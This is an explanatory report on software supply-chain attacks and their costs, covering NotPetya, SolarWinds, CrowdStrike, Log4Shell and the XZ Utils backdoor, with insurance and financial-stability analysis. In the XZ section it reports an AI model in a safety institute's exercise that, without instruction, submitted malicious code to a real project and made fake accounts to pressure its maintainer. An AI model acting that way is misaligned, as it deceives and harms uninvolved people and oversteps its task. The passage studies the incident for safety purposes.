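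NotPetya used two tools to spread inside a company's network. The first, EternalBlue, was a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency developed and a hacking group leaked in April 2017. Microsoft had already released a patch, but many firms hadn't installed it, reportedly for fear that updates would interfere with their other software. The second, Mimikatz, finds administrators' passwords in an infected computer's memory. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), the main economic study of the attack, explains that NotPetya could enter one unpatched computer, take the passwords from its memory and use them to get into the others on the network, even if those were all patched.

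NotPetya encrypted each computer's data and demanded $300 in bitcoin, but its creators had done all they could to make recovery very unlikely, according to ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017). Crosignani and colleagues attribute the attack to Russian military intelligence, which wanted to paralyse Ukraine's banks, firms and government. Ukraine's cyber police confirmed that the attack affected more than 2,000 companies there. NotPetya also encrypted computers in at least 65 countries and caused an estimated $10 billion in total damage, according to CyOTE.

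NotPetya spread out of Ukraine through the internal networks of multinational companies. Their Ukrainian subsidiaries needed local tax software, and the subsidiaries' computers were connected to the rest of the group. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications over ten days. At its terminals in the Port of New York and New Jersey, the computers, phones and gates stopped working and staff switched to paper. Maersk handled most of its business by hand during those ten days, and its volume fell by only 20 per cent.

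Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and over 4,500 newspaper articles for victims outside Ukraine and Russia. They found eight listed firms with usable data, whose reported costs total about $1.8 billion.

| Firm | Home country | Reported cost | Main disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | United States | $670 million | Could not fill orders for some products, including vaccines |
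| FedEx | United States | $400 million | Delays at its European business, TNT Express, for over six weeks |
| Maersk | Denmark | $300 million | Shipping and port terminals |
| Mondelez | United States | $180 million | Global food logistics |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Britain | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing at several sites |
| Nuance | United States | $92 million | Dictation and transcription for hospitals |
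| Beiersdorf | Germany | $43 million | Email down for days, sales delayed |
| WPP | Britain | $15 million | Limited, because its systems were not fully integrated |

WPP, an advertising group, suffered less damage because NotPetya had fewer connections to spread through. Security engineers limit connections on purpose, a practice called network segmentation. A teaching case from Columbia University's school of international affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2022) uses Maersk to show why segmentation and a good data recovery plan matter. Both also limit the damage from an open-source compromise, since neither depends on how the attacker first got in.

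### What the victims' customers lost

A hospital supplier that ships through Maersk can lose money even if none of its own computers are infected. To measure such losses, Crosignani and colleagues combined a database of almost a million customer-supplier relationships with the accounts of 15,781 firms from 2014 to 2018. They identified 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight firms.

They compared each customer with unaffected firms in the same country, industry and size group. In their example, two American makers of medical equipment are alike except that one ships with Maersk and the other with Evergreen Marine. NotPetya stops Maersk, which has a Ukrainian subsidiary, but doesn't affect Evergreen. Suppose the first maker's profits then fall from 5 to 4 per cent of its assets, while the second's rise from 5 to 5.3 per cent. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes,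 a loss of 1.3 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that happened to both firms, such as a change in demand for medical equipment. It relies on the customers and their comparison groups having moved in parallel before the attack, which they did.

The actual estimate was also 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of the median firm's profitability. The statistical range was wide, roughly 0.1 to 2.5 points, but the result changed little with other comparison groups, including one limited to firms that bought from the same industries. As one would expect, customers with one to four suppliers in the same industry as the firm that was hit lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more lost nothing measurable.

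Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight firms reported. *Pirates without borders*, the journal version (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva 2023, *Journal of Financial Economics*), gives the same factor of four. That factor is much less certain than the finding that customers lost money. Using the averages in the 2021 revision, a loss of 1.3 per cent of the customers' profits comes to $7.3 billion. But the measured effect was a loss equal to 1.3 per cent of their assets, which would come to about $118 billion a year. The larger sum isn't believable either, because the biggest quarter of the customers held four-fifths of the assets and may have lost a smaller share than the rest. The researchers call their figure conservative, and it is probably best treated as a rough lower estimate.

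The losses also stopped spreading fairly soon. Neither the eight firms' suppliers nor the customers' customers suffered a significant drop in profits. The affected customers kept up employment and investment by spending their reserves and borrowing more. American banks charged them higher interest because they thought the customers were more likely to default, but the customers missed no more payments than similar firms. Afterwards, the customers were more likely to drop the supplier that had failed them and find new ones in the same industry. Open-source users have less chance to switch in this way when the competing suppliers all use the same library.

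### Merck and the war exclusion

Insurance spreads a loss beyond the firm that suffers it, but only if the insurer pays. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for NotPetya damage under "all risks" property policies. That is more than twice the $670 million in the table, which includes only 2017 costs. Merck's insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded damage from hostile or warlike action by a government, and Western governments had blamed the attack on the Russian military.

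A New Jersey trial court sided with Merck in January 2022, and an appeals court upheld the decision in May 2023. According to Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication, the court held that the war exclusion applied only if military action was involved. Sams (2023), in *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack*, quotes the judges' view that the insurers' reading "stretched the meaning of ‘hostile’ to its outer limit". Eight insurers were still contesting $699 million of cover at the time of the appeals ruling.

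The state's Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to hear their appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). But in January 2024, just before the oral argument, Merck and the remaining insurers settled on confidential terms. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) notes that the argument could have led to a national precedent. Without one, a firm hit by another country's cyberattack still can't be sure that an exclusion like Merck's won't apply, and insurers can rewrite the clause in new policies.

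### SolarWinds: 18,000 downloads and fewer than 100 break-ins

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that large organizations use to monitor their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service had broken into SolarWinds' systems by January 2019, and from February 2020 it put a backdoor (a hidden way in) into Orion updates, which customers could download from late March to early June. Once installed, the backdoor waited about two weeks, collected information about the system and contacted the attackers, who decided whether to go further. A security firm found evidence of the campaign only in November 2020, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO.

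The attackers hacked fewer than 100 SolarWinds customers, according to the company's *An investigative update of the cyberattack*. Early reports said 18,000, which was SolarWinds' count of customers who had downloaded an affected version. Some of them never installed it. Others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact anyone. The attackers were interested in very few of the rest.

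Exposure means having the bad code, and harm means suffering a loss because of it. SolarWinds estimated that attackers broke into less than 0.6 per cent of its potentially exposed customers. The company had an interest in a low number and based it partly on a sample of internet address lookups, but American government estimates agreed. The few victims were important, and included nine federal agencies.

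How many of the 18,000 suffered depended largely on what the attackers wanted, so a low ratio of harm to exposure doesn't mean that a product is safe. The attackers were spies, and each extra break-in raised the risk that someone would notice them. GAO warned that they could have used the same access for far more destructive operations. Such an attack might look like NotPetya, whose creators let it destroy whatever it reached without choosing among the victims.

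The attackers inserted the backdoor in Orion's build system, the automated system that turns source code into the finished program. They left the source code itself unchanged, so a reviewer who read every line of it would have found nothing. Open-source projects have build systems too, and public source code helps against this kind of attack only if someone also checks that the released program matches it.

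### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, Windows computers around the world crashed and showed a blue error screen. A defective update to Falcon, a security product from the American company CrowdStrike, caused the crashes, and no attacker was involved. Fortune (2024) reported that Mac and Linux machines kept working because the update was for Windows only. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that 8.5 million devices had crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines.

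The small percentage is misleading because CrowdStrike's customers include many large companies that others rely on. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), by the insurance firm Parametrix, estimated direct losses for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The outage affected 125 of them, which lost about $44 million each on average. It affected all six airlines in the group, which together lost about $860 million, nearly half a per cent of a year's revenue. The 130 manufacturers together lost only $36 million, although their combined revenue was eighteen times that of the airlines. Healthcare companies lost the most, $1.9 billion, followed by banks with $1.1 billion.

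Parametrix, which sells insurance against such events, published these estimates five days after the outage. The $5.4 billion total leaves out smaller companies, public bodies, almost all firms outside the United States and the passengers who missed their flights. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to pay no more than 10 to 20 per cent of it. The modelling company CyberCube made a preliminary estimate that the whole cyber insurance market would lose $400 million to $1.5 billion, which CIO Dive reported could be the market's worst single loss in 20 years.

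China largely escaped the CrowdStrike outage. Very few organizations there buy from CrowdStrike, which has spoken openly about cyber threats from Beijing, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei dominate cloud computing, according to the BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown*. The victims were mainly foreign firms. Guests complained, for example, that they couldn't check in to Sheraton, Marriott and Hyatt hotels in Chinese cities. QAX, a Beijing security company, counted "tens of thousands" of affected installations, according to Feng's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft outage* in the South China Morning Post. QAX used the outage to recommend Chinese suppliers like itself, but the BBC also reports that the damage in China was limited.

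This is good evidence for the monoculture argument. China used different products and fared better, and no emergency measure taken that day explains the difference. But China still relies on shared open-source code. Huawei employees contribute to OpenSSL, so a serious flaw in that library could affect both Chinese and American clouds. Domestic products also carry a risk, because a faulty update from a dominant Chinese supplier would concentrate the damage in China.

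### How insurers model losses that arrive together

Insurance works because most misfortunes are independent. An insurer with 10,000 customers can't predict which of them will have a fire, but it can predict the average loss quite well. Let σ be the standard deviation of one customer's yearly loss (a measure of how much it varies), n the number of customers and ρ the correlation between the losses of any two, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. The standard deviation of the average loss is then

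σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ).

With 10,000 customers and no correlation, this is 1 per cent of σ. With a correlation of only 0.01, it is 10 per cent. Having a million customers instead would barely reduce it, because the second term under the root does not shrink. A shared library or security product raises the correlation, ρ.

Modellers therefore treat catastrophes separately from everyday claims. They look for single points of failure, meaning companies or services whose failure would disrupt many customers at once, then estimate how often each might fail and add up the claims that would follow. S&P Global reported that CrowdStrike's customers included many firms that CyberCube classifies as single points of failure, so the outage spread beyond CrowdStrike's direct users. Parametrix advises insurers to spread their business across industries, service providers and company sizes. Diversifying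 in this way is harder for open-source libraries buried inside other products.

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published the best-known public scenario in October 2023. PYMNTS's *Lloyd's of London* describes a scenario in which hackers put malicious code into software that financial firms use to confirm transactions. A major payment system fails, and businesses far outside finance can no longer operate as normal. Lloyd's' *Counting the economic cost* also lists lost productivity and a fall in consumer confidence among the modelled effects. The model measures the loss in economic output across 107 countries over five years.

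The resulting loss is $3.5 trillion, with the largest shares in the United States ($1.1 trillion) and China ($470 billion), according to Carrier Management (2023). Worldwide cyber insurance premiums totaled about $9.2 billion in 2022, so insurers could have paid only a tiny part of that loss.

That $3.5 trillion is a weighted average of the losses at three severities, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion in Infosecurity Magazine's summary. The worst case can have a weight of at most about 9 per cent, because the average is so close to the bottom of the range. Moving one percentage point of weight from the mildest case to the worst would add nearly $140 billion, so the average depends heavily on a judgement about events that nobody has seen. Even the loss in the mildest case is 220 times the $10 billion estimate for NotPetya. The scenario is useful for working out which countries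 and industries would suffer, but is weak evidence of how much they would lose.

### What AI does to the estimates

The newest estimates concern AI systems that find vulnerabilities. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it withheld from general release because it could find and exploit flaws. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) estimates how far an insurer's loss ratio, meaning claims as a percentage of premiums, could rise before the insurer could raise its prices. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and expects a loss ratio of 50 per cent plans to pay $50 million in claims. CyberCube's model gives a 25 per cent chance that the ratio ends up 10 points higher in a year, a 10 per cent chance that it ends up 20 points higher, and a low single-digit percentage chance that it ends up 30 points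 higher. A 30-point rise would cost this insurer another $30 million.

These odds don't measure the effect of AI, because they were already in the model and CyberCube presented Mythos as a reason to review them. A 30-point rise has happened before, in 2019, when rented ransomware spread rapidly among criminals and a serious Windows vulnerability became known. CyberCube's catastrophe model can also run in a "High" frequency mode, for periods when attacks become easier or attackers less inhibited. CyberCube thought both might now be true, but it hadn't yet worked out how much AI would also help defenders.

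Others in the insurance industry have reached similar conclusions without publishing odds. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry’s Glass Jaw* puts insured cyber losses for 2025 at $4 billion to $6 billion, up from $500 million six years earlier, and suggests that actuaries reconsider how often they expect attacks, especially on services that many companies share. The insurer Beazley has bought more than $1 billion of protection against cyber losses that hit many of its customers at once, according to Insurance Business' *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?*.

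The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and central banks worry instead about whether payments and markets would keep working. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a June 2026 note for the IMF by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, describes a chain of events without calculating a loss. In this chain, AI makes it more likely that attackers find a flaw in software that banks share and use it against many of them within a short time. If several banks then stop making payments at once, the operational problem can lead to a loss of confidence.

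According to the note, the harm might be worse in poorer countries because banks there use the same software as everyone else but often have fewer people to install fixes, so they may stay exposed for longer after a fix comes out. Banco de España, Spain's central bank, likewise argued in *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) that containing the systemic risk would take close international coordination. It also noted that early access to Mythos had gone to a small group of American firms.

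### Why no cyber event has caused a financial crisis

Sceptics of all these models reply that no cyber event has yet caused a financial crisis, and the measured cases support them. NotPetya may have been the most damaging cyberattack in history, but its victims' customers kept their workers and repaid their loans. The CrowdStrike outage affected three-quarters of the largest American banks and healthcare firms but did not start a run on any bank. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that the Lloyd's researchers gave their scenario only about a 3.3 per cent chance, or once in 30 years, and that the British government's own research found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely.

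These events caused no crisis partly because they came at good times. Crosignani and colleagues note that NotPetya's disruption was temporary and came during an economic expansion, when companies had reserves and banks were willing to lend. In the autumn of 2008, companies facing the same loss would have had neither reserves nor willing lenders. Adrian and colleagues point to technical failures in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and the euro area's in February 2025, which showed that operational trouble can reach core financial markets. Those failures caused no crisis either, so they don't show how severe the damage could be.

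The record is also too short to rule out a rare disaster. Even if the Lloyd's scenario has a 3.3 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through 20 years without it is 0.967²⁰, or about 51 per cent. Almost all of the 20-year record also dates from before attackers could use AI to search shared code for flaws.

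## From 2021: Log4Shell and the flaw buried inside other software

In December 2021, a critical flaw became public in Log4j, a Java logging library. The flaw, soon nicknamed Log4Shell, let a stranger take control of a computer by getting it to record a line of text. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages and products, whose users often didn't know it was there. Nobody had a list of everyone affected, whereas SolarWinds and CrowdStrike could look up their customers.

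### How a line in a log became a command

Programs keep logs so that engineers can see afterwards what happened. A website might record each visitor's browser, each failed login and each search. Developers could put special expressions in a log message, which Log4j replaced with values such as the version of Java in use. But Log4j also looked for these expressions in text from strangers.

*The Race to the Vulnerable* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps of an attack. The attacker sends a web request with an expression in the field that normally holds the browser's name. The expression calls for a lookup through JNDI, Java's standard interface to directory services, and includes the address of a server the attacker controls. When the website logs that field, Log4j finds the expression and contacts the server. The reply causes the victim's machine to download Java code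 and run it with the permissions of the program that was keeping the log.

Log4Shell came from a feature that worked more or less as designed, whereas Heartbleed came from a forgotten check. In July 2013 a member of the open-source community requested the feature, JNDI lookups, and supplied the code, which Log4j's volunteer maintainers accepted, according to the US government's inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The Board concluded that a reviewer who understood JNDI's risks could have spotted the problem, but the volunteers lacked the resources for such a review. A talk at a 2016 security conference showed how to abuse JNDI. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported that strangers could do this through Log4j.

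The attacker needed no password, and no user had to click anything. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* that the program had to log outside text and its Java settings had to allow code from elsewhere. The program also had to be able to reach the attacker's server. These conditions didn't depend on who ran the program or in which country. A bank in Osaka and a clinic in Ohio were equally exposed if both logged the names people typed into a login form. The vulnerable program didn't have to face the internet. A public website might pass a customer's name to an invoicing program inside the company, and the lookup would happen there.

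### How much of Maven Central depended on it

On 16 December 2021, Google (2021) counted 35,863 packages on Maven Central, the main Java registry, that had at least one version depending on the affected code. They made up more than 8 per cent of the registry, whereas the average security advisory there affects 2 per cent of packages and the median one less than 0.1 per cent. Only about 7,000 of the packages depended on Log4j directly. In more than 80 per cent, Log4j was at least two levels down in the chain of dependencies. In a majority it was five levels down, and in some as many as nine.

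Google soon halved the total. The CVE entry had named two parts of Log4j, but was corrected to show that only log4j-core had the flaw. Counting that part alone, Google found over 17,000 affected packages on 19 December, roughly 4 per cent of the registry. The breakdown by depth comes from the first count, so it is only a rough guide to the smaller set.

Less than a week after the disclosure, maintainers had fixed 4,620 of the original 35,863 packages, or 13 per cent. Google's corrected figure for 19 December is 25 per cent. The share rose because the total had shrunk to 17,000, a quarter of which is about 4,250 packages. After earlier critical advisories on Maven Central, fewer than half of the affected packages had ever received a fix.

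Java's conventions slow repairs. Unlike many npm packages, a Java package usually names one exact version of each dependency, so to pick up a fix, its maintainer has to change that version and publish a new release.

### Waiting for four releases

Suppose a hospital's booking program uses a reporting library, which uses a search library, which uses a storage library, which uses Log4j. Log4j's first repaired version came out on 10 December 2021. The storage library's maintainers must adopt that version and publish their own release before the search library's maintainers can adopt that release and publish theirs, and so on up to the booking program, four levels above Log4j.

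Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Sight, Still at Risk*, provide waiting times for such a chain. They traced 2,676 CVEs through more than 132,000 Java projects and measured the time from a project's last faulty release to its next, clean one. The medians for levels one to four were 40, 40, 41 and 44 days. The total is

40 + 40 + 41 + 44 = 165 days,

so the hospital gets its repair on 24 May 2022, although nobody in the chain was unusually slow.

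The actual delays were much longer. At level four, the median time from the publication of a CVE to the repair was 584 days. The sum of 165 days is probably lower because it treats each project as if it adopted the fix in its next release. The time for each level is measured from the last faulty release, so it leaves out the time during which a project published earlier releases with the old version still inside. Medians of separate steps also don't add up exactly to the median of the whole.

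Other studies used different measures of the wait at a single level. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) found that packages took a median of 151 days to adopt an available fix in a direct dependency. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) looked at Dependabot, which proposes updates automatically. Projects that used it for routine version updates took a median of 10.4 days, compared with 110.6 days for those without it.

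| Source of the waiting time | Days per level | Days for four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues, routine automated updates | 10.4 | 42 |
| Przymus and colleagues, fix in the next release | 40 to 44 | 165 |
| Hasan and colleagues, no Dependabot | 110.6 | 442 |
| *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* | 151 | 604 |

The first row is more an optimistic scenario than a forecast. Only 8.5 per cent of the adoptions that Hasan and colleagues observed were in projects with routine updates switched on, and those projects may be better maintained anyway. The researchers could date an adoption in only 1,677 of the 44,450 cases in which a project was exposed, so their medians leave out projects that never updated.

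A team can sometimes switch to the repaired Log4j without waiting for the libraries in between to update. Java's tools use whichever version of a package appears first in the dependency graph, so the hospital's developers can list the repaired version in their own program and override the one the storage library specifies. This works only if the developers know that Log4j is there and the libraries in between can run with the new version. A hospital that bought its booking program as a finished product has to wait for the supplier.

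### The first days of attacks

Apache, the foundation behind Log4j, thought an embargo was impractical for such a widely used library, and the maintainers worked on the fix in public from 29 November. On 9 December BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posted a partly blacked-out picture of an exploit on WeChat, and Apache brought the release forward to 10 December. One technology company had seen the exploit in use on 1 December, but thought it looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no other evidence of its use before 9 December. Chinese regulators reportedly penalised Alibaba for not telling them promptly about the flaw.

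Then the volume rose quickly. Five days after disclosure, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second. *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025) reports that the company blocked an average of about 19,000 requests a minute from 10 to 13 December. The paper gives the total for those four days as 27.4 million, but 19,000 requests a minute adds up to about that many in a single day.

Researchers track where such attempts come from using network telescopes, blocks of unused internet addresses that nobody has an ordinary reason to contact. Hiesgen and colleagues found that the first probe reached an American telescope late on 9 December from a British network, and that the first in Europe arrived the next afternoon. Over two months, machines in China and the United States together sent more than 60 per cent of the probes at each of three European telescopes, while machines in Russia sent more than 60 per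 cent at the American one. At a telescope in India, Singh and colleagues found that 24 per cent of December's traffic came from the United States, 22 per cent from Germany, 12 per cent from Argentina and 9 per cent from China.

Attackers can rent or hijack machines anywhere, so these machine locations are poor evidence of who was behind an attack. A few machines can also dominate the counts. Two addresses at a single Russian hosting company caused the largest peaks at the American telescope.

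There is less information about victims. Israel's cyber directorate told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had seen about 3 million attempts to exploit the flaw and had dealt quickly with those that succeeded. Security companies saw criminals use the flaw to install cryptocurrency-mining programs and, from January 2022, ransomware. They also saw state-backed groups using it. A wave of attacks that began on 19 January hit VMware Horizon, a commercial product for working on a computer remotely. Horizon was proprietary, but it contained the flawed open-source code.

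Attackers moved just as fast with React2Shell, a flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use to build pages on the server. Lachlan Davidson, an independent researcher, reported it to Meta on 29 November 2025, and it became public on 3 December, according to CyberInsider. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes scanning and attempted break-ins within hours. Amazon identified two groups linked to China among the attackers, one of which usually targets organizations in Latin America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers*. Kino and Yano's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) describes a single system that several attackers broke into. Mass attacks on Log4Shell had also begun within about a day, so the two cases differ more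 in how long the maintainers had before disclosure. Log4j's maintainers had 15 days between the private report and the WeChat post, while React's had four between report and disclosure.

### Why the predicted catastrophe did not come

Jen Easterly, then head of the American cyber agency CISA, called Log4Shell one of the most serious flaws of her career, if not the most serious. Seven months later, the Cyber Safety Review Board had consulted nearly 80 organizations and individuals and knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. The board was surprised that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted.

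The Board pointed out that no central record of Log4j break-ins existed, that many organizations collected no information about them, and that reporting was mostly voluntary. A good number of quiet intrusions, especially by spies, therefore probably went uncounted, although a closed hospital or a failed power grid would have been noticed.

The large number of probes also made the danger look greater than it was. Akamai judged that about 57 per cent of the activity in the first week came from known malicious actors, and researchers and security companies accounted for much of the rest. A probe also doesn't necessarily lead to a break-in. Applications log different pieces of text, so an attacker has to guess where to put the expression, and the attack fails if the program can't connect to the attacker's server.

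Defenders also deserve a good deal of the credit. One person told the Board that "no one in the industry was sleeping that weekend". By Google's count, only about a quarter of the affected packages had a fix by 19 December, so repaired packages can't have been the main protection at first. Engineers instead worked directly on running systems, which they could do without anyone else in the chain publishing a release. They blocked suspicious requests, cut off outgoing connections, deleted the file that contained the JNDI feature, or unplugged machines.

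It is hard to say how much was due to this effort and how much to the difficulty of the attack. In the years since the emergency effort ended, attackers have kept trying and many copies have remained unrepaired, but no catastrophe has followed. This suggests that most of the remaining copies are hard to reach or never log anything an attacker can control.

Log4Shell exposed organizations worldwide and required a great deal of emergency work from them at the same time, although the known break-ins were scattered. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on this work, about a year's work for 16 people. Researchers kept finding further flaws in Log4j, so a careful organization that had installed the first repair on 10 December had to consider new versions on 14, 18 and 28 December. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the emergency work had delayed repairs of other vulnerabilities.

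### Four years of old copies

The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

Download figures fit that forecast so far. In early 2022, nearly half of all Log4j downloads were of vulnerable versions, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. A year after the disclosure, the share was one in four, according to Cloud Wars. In 2025 it was 13 per cent, or more than 42 million downloads, according to Sonatype, which operates Maven Central.

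The share varies a lot by country. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) compared the ten countries with the most developers and found 29 per cent in India, 28 per cent in China and 22 per cent in Japan, against 9 per cent in the United States and 8 per cent in both Brazil and France. The fix became available to all of them on the same day, free of charge. Sonatype blames habits such as copying old build files from one project to the next, and indirect dependencies that no team feels responsible for.

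But downloads are a poor guide to what is installed, because many are repeat fetches by automated build systems. In December 2023 the security company Veracode reported that only 2.8 per cent of more than 38,000 applications, at nearly 3,900 organizations, ran versions with the original flaw, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*. Another 32 per cent used Log4j 1, which has had no support since 2015 and has its own unrepaired flaws.

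Singh and colleagues were still recording attempts to exploit Log4Shell in India in October 2025, although from far fewer sources than at first. In 2023, six addresses in Poland sent 95 per cent of the traffic, and in 2025, 24 addresses in Germany sent nearly 99 per cent. Scanning the internet for a four-year-old flaw takes so few resources that a handful of machines can keep doing it.

### The list of ingredients

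Much of the work in December 2021 was finding out which software contained Log4j. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of a product's components and their versions. A hospital with an SBOM for each of its 200 software products could have searched them for log4j-core in minutes and known which suppliers to call. Without SBOMs, it would have had to ask every supplier and wait for answers. CISA compiled a public list of affected products during the emergency, with help from the Dutch cyber security centre and outside researchers.

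An SBOM shortens the search for affected software, but it doesn't make a repair arrive sooner. With one, the hospital in the four-level example would have known on the first day that its booking program contained Log4j, and could have cut off the program's outgoing connections. It would still have needed four releases to get a repaired version in the normal way.

The lists that existed in 2021 were of little help. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke with groups representing organizations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having found Log4j with them. The lists described components inconsistently, often left out version numbers, and were hard to process automatically. Karwasz, who leads Apache's logging projects, confirms in *Lessons from Log4Shell* that few teams had a reliable SBOM. Log4j now publishes one to Maven Central, although two maintainers still do most of the project's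 work. Elsewhere progress seems slower. DigiCert's *State of Software Supply Chain Security* (2026) found that nearly half of organizations rate their own programmes as advanced while their SBOM practices lag, though DigiCert has a commercial interest in the subject.

There is less evidence on how accurate SBOMs are, and it isn't reassuring. Sonatype warns that SBOMs increasingly list what scanning tools can detect, which may differ from what the software runs. GitHub's automatically generated lists, for example, are most likely to miss a library buried as deep as Log4j was.

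Even a perfect SBOM can lead to false alarms if a company checks it against an inaccurate vulnerability entry. Google had the dependency data for all of Maven Central, but its first count was twice as high as the corrected one because the CVE entry named a harmless part of Log4j. Apache's logging team is now testing automatically generated statements of whether a product can actually reach a flaw in one of its components. With these, the hospital could start with the products that an attacker could exploit.

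## 2024 to 2026: Malicious releases, from XZ Utils to self-spreading packages

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were accidental flaws in ordinary releases, whereas a malicious release contains code that an attacker added on purpose. The attacker who put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library, first worked on it for more than two years, and spent the first 17 months earning permission to publish its releases. Since then, other attackers have mostly stolen publishing credentials instead, using code that takes them from one victim and infects that victim's packages within minutes.

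### How a stranger became a maintainer of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files, and nearly every Linux system includes its library, liblzma. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained it unpaid. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, useful patch, then kept sending more. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by Russ Cox, a programmer at Google, uses public emails and code changes to reconstruct what happened next.

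In the spring of 2022, people unknown to the project began complaining on the XZ mailing list. "Jigar Kumar" said that patches waited too long, and "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin answered in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". They replied that he should hand it over to someone else. Neither name has a known history outside such emails, so the attacker probably invented both.

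Collin gave Jia Tan more and more of the work. Jia Tan could change the code directly by early 2023 and first published a release that March. Most of the contributions were real improvements. Stronger passwords would not have helped, because the attacker's publishing credential was genuine.

AI agents can now invent supporters, which once took a patient human. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a hacking exercise with internet access and with the models' safeguards against cyber misuse turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The agents did all this within four days. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and AISI found no resulting harm. A faulty task description made the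 exercise look unsolvable in some runs, but the model also misbehaved in runs without that fault. In its own October assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI later replayed the scenario, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, reports that telling the model its target was a real, uninvolved person did not lower the rate of attacks.

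### From a compression library to remote login

Jia Tan published XZ 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024 and 5.6.1 on 9 March. Both contained a backdoor, which the attacker had split between two places.

The harmful program was in the project's public source code, disguised as damaged compressed files for testing whether XZ copes with bad input. Such files are unreadable by design, so a reviewer had no reason to look inside. They did nothing until a script unpacked them and built them into the library, and that script was only in the release archive, the bundle of source code that a maintainer prepares for downstream users. Release archives normally contain a few generated files that the public source lacks, so an extra one didn't stand out. Anyone who built XZ straight from the public source got a clean library, while Linux distributions, which built from the archive, could get the backdoor.

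The attacker's target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify it to notify systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux machines, when OpenSSH is ready. The modified version loads a systemd library that needs liblzma, so the compression library ran inside OpenSSH with administrator privileges.

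From there, the backdoor intercepted a step in checking login keys. Only someone with a particular secret key could use it, which let them run commands on the machine without an account. Outsiders couldn't have identified the affected servers by scanning the internet. OpenSSH's developers had reviewed none of this code because OpenSSH itself doesn't depend on it.

### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer and PostgreSQL developer, was measuring the database's speed on a machine running Debian's unstable version when he noticed that failed logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. A login that should have taken about 0.3 seconds took 0.8. Freund traced the delay to liblzma, found the hidden script, and posted *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* to a public security mailing list on 29 March 2024.

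By then the malicious versions had reached the testing and unstable branches of Debian, Fedora's development version and the Fedora 40 pre-release, openSUSE's fast-moving Tumbleweed, and Kali, a distribution for security testers. Arch Linux shipped them too, but its OpenSSH does not load liblzma. The stable versions of Debian and Ubuntu did not have them, and neither did Red Hat's commercial Linux. Most servers in banks and hospitals would use one of these. Fedora 40 and Ubuntu 24.04 were due in late April, less than four weeks away. The day before Freund's post, Jia Tan had asked Ubuntu to take version 5.6.1.

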